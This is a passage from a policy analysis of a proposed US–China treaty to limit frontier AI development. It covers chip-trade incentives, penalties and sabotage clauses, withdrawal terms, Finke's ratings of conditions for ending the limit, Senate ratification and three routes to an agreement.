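Access to chips is the main reward in the draft. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would normally be illegal. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way. This would be a big change for China, because the United States would have to lift most of its controls on AI chips. Washington could still veto sales of the machines that make the chips. Inspectors would check that China used the chips to run models rather than to train stronger ones.

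This reward will shrink as China builds its own chip supply. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, unless the parties prevented it.

The United States already has the chips, so it would gain mainly from China's restraint. An American government that considered the danger small would have little reason to accept the draft treaty.

The AI industry also has far more to lose than the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals did. Scher compares the CFC market, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value, then $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap, since a company's value is much larger than its yearly sales. Scher's own rough guess is that the AI industry is around thirty times larger than the CFC industry was.

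### Penalties for cheating or staying out

If one party accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage, seize or destroy the chips involved, even in a country that has not joined the treaty. The other parties promise not to treat this as aggression.

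The threat is believable against a small country with a secret data centre, but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and could veto any finding that they had cheated. Barrett's point about credible punishment applies here, since most governments would rather forgive a violation than risk a nuclear war. Between these two countries, the real penalty for cheating is that the other would resume development. This deters cheating only if the country that resumes later can still catch up.

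The clause could also discourage states from joining, because each would agree in advance that others may attack its territory based on their own judgment of the evidence, although the council would review the attack afterwards.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a technology that could make penalties less violent. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. If two blocs distrusted each other's designs, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Scher and colleagues mention a related option, in which chips would need regular licences from several countries. A country that cheated would then lose the use of its chips without anyone attacking it.

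However, each government would give its rival some control over its own computers. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in the licensing system to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

### Leaving the agreement

Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that time, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. The researchers found no close precedent for these terms.

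The terms would make it harder for a government to agree to a limit and then leave as soon as the limit became a burden. They would also make governments more cautious about signing, because a country that changed its mind would lose most of its AI hardware. If the United States or China left and refused to hand over its chips, the others would have few safe ways to make it comply.

### When the limit should end

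A government may also hesitate to join if it doesn't know when the limit will end. Finke surveyed the terms on duration and withdrawal in nine arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None of the treaties defines when it has achieved its purpose and should end. The terms mainly cover what happens if a state wants to leave before then.

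This matters more for AI, because a government could lose a lot from a limit that outlasts the danger. Suppose a government gains 10 a year from a limit while frontier AI is dangerous and loses 15 a year from it afterwards. If the danger lasts five years and the limit then ends, the government gains 50 in total. But if a rival has to agree before the limit can end, the rival might refuse for another ten years, and the government would lose 150 over that time. If the probability of this is p, the expected gain from joining is 50 − 150p, so the government should join only if p is below one third.

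A right to leave without penalty on a year's notice would reduce the possible loss to 15, making it worthwhile for the government to join even if it was sure that its rival would refuse. The government would be much less reassured if leaving meant losing its chips. In their draft, Scher and colleagues require the consent of both the United States and China to relax the limit. They suggest some conditions for relaxing it, including a years-long record of success in making AI safe, but leave the details open.

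Finke proposes four properties that a good condition for relaxing the limit should have, listed here in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: each state keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: all the parties can tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

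The table gives Finke's ratings of seven approaches. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
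| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agree on the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one author's judgements, but they show why the choice is difficult. Progress in safety is the most accurate test, but experts disagree on how to measure it.

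Finke recommends combining several approaches. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

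The notice period is short because Finke worries about countries outside the agreement. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so a longer notice period might let one of them catch up before the parties could respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could reach the frontier.

This plan makes joining less risky, but it gives an advantage to whichever party most wants to resume development. That party can end the limit just by rejecting the conditions and the extension. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the advantage goes to the party that most wants to keep the limit. Companies could also spend the five years preparing to race when the limit expires.

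### Getting a treaty through the US Senate

The Senate's two-thirds rule means that 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. Neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after President Barack Obama promised to spend more on modernising nuclear weapons. The nuclear test ban treaty failed in 1999 with 48 votes in favour.

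The Senate can also influence the terms before negotiators finish. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for rich countries, and President Bill Clinton never submitted it to the Senate for ratification. Senators would probably object just as strongly to an AI treaty with easier terms for China.

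Majorities in both houses of Congress could also approve an AI agreement that is not a treaty in the American sense, as they did with the SALT I limits on offensive missiles in 1972. A president could try to act alone, but a successor could reverse that decision more easily, so China would have less reason to rely on it.

Congress would have to pass new laws, because the limits would apply to private companies. A ban on research would face a constitutional challenge over free speech. The closest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

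In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leaders want. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the United States would ratify.

### Acting before the technology spreads

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that governments should seek restraint before a technology is militarised or becomes hard to restrict. Restraint is harder once companies have released a model or nuclear planners have begun to rely on it. The ban on blinding lasers supports this argument, but the 1899 ban on gas shells, which also came early, failed.

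Acting early lowers the stakes only if governments do not yet expect much from the technology. The United States and China already expect a great deal from frontier AI, including models not yet trained, so they may no longer see a limit as a small sacrifice.

There is also a technical case for acting early that does not depend on what governments expect. Scher and colleagues point out that dangerous models are harder to control once they exist and that chips are harder to track once they have spread.

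Shaw and colleagues doubt that existing treaty bodies can move fast enough. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed text, and negotiators had already removed every mention of AI from the draft. Shaw and colleagues instead favor a series of meetings between AI companies, governments and weapons experts. The first, held in California in April 2026, brought together more than 100 people and led to seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The principles are not binding, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that many companies and investors do not yet see this as their responsibility.

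### Three routes to an agreement

The most direct route is a deal between the United States and China that other countries join later. Only two governments would have to agree at first, and in Barrett's model two patient states can keep even a demanding bargain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up, which would give the United States and China time to bring others in.

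The best objection to a binding agreement is that nothing happens unless the two countries with the most to lose go first. Some American analysts reject such agreements entirely. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that both countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power.

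Willing states could instead write a treaty without the leading powers, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could then agree on strict terms without a veto from the United States or China. A few of them would also have leverage, because the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. If suppliers sold only to countries that accepted monitoring, the restriction would affect even the United States.

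But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so it is unlikely to use its chips as leverage against American policy. A landmine ban helps the countries that join even if the great powers stay out, because the members clear their own land. A limit on frontier AI would not protect its members if an American or Chinese company built a dangerous model. A treaty without the great powers therefore seems better suited to particular applications, such as autonomous weapons, than to frontier development.

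The third route starts with nonbinding steps and makes them binding later. In the version Scher and colleagues outline, the United States and China would first promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would follow. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 fits the early part of this plan.

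Supporters argue that small steps build trust and give inspectors practice. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not require anyone to cut emissions, but the Montreal Protocol followed only two years later. Critics reply that a weak agreement lets leaders take credit for solving a problem and reduces the pressure to do more. The companion draft advises against starting with smaller steps on the grounds that AI development is already out of hand.

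The evidence on early steps is mixed. The ozone agreements became stronger over time, but support for declarations on military AI declined. Neither case shows how much the early step mattered, because the 1985 report of the Antarctic ozone hole and the 2025 change of American government may also have affected the outcomes.

A weak agreement is probably more useful if it produces something a binding one would need, such as a tested method for inspecting a data centre or a shared register of chips. Negotiators could also include a deadline for the parties to decide on binding limits, which would make it harder for leaders to stop at the weak agreement.
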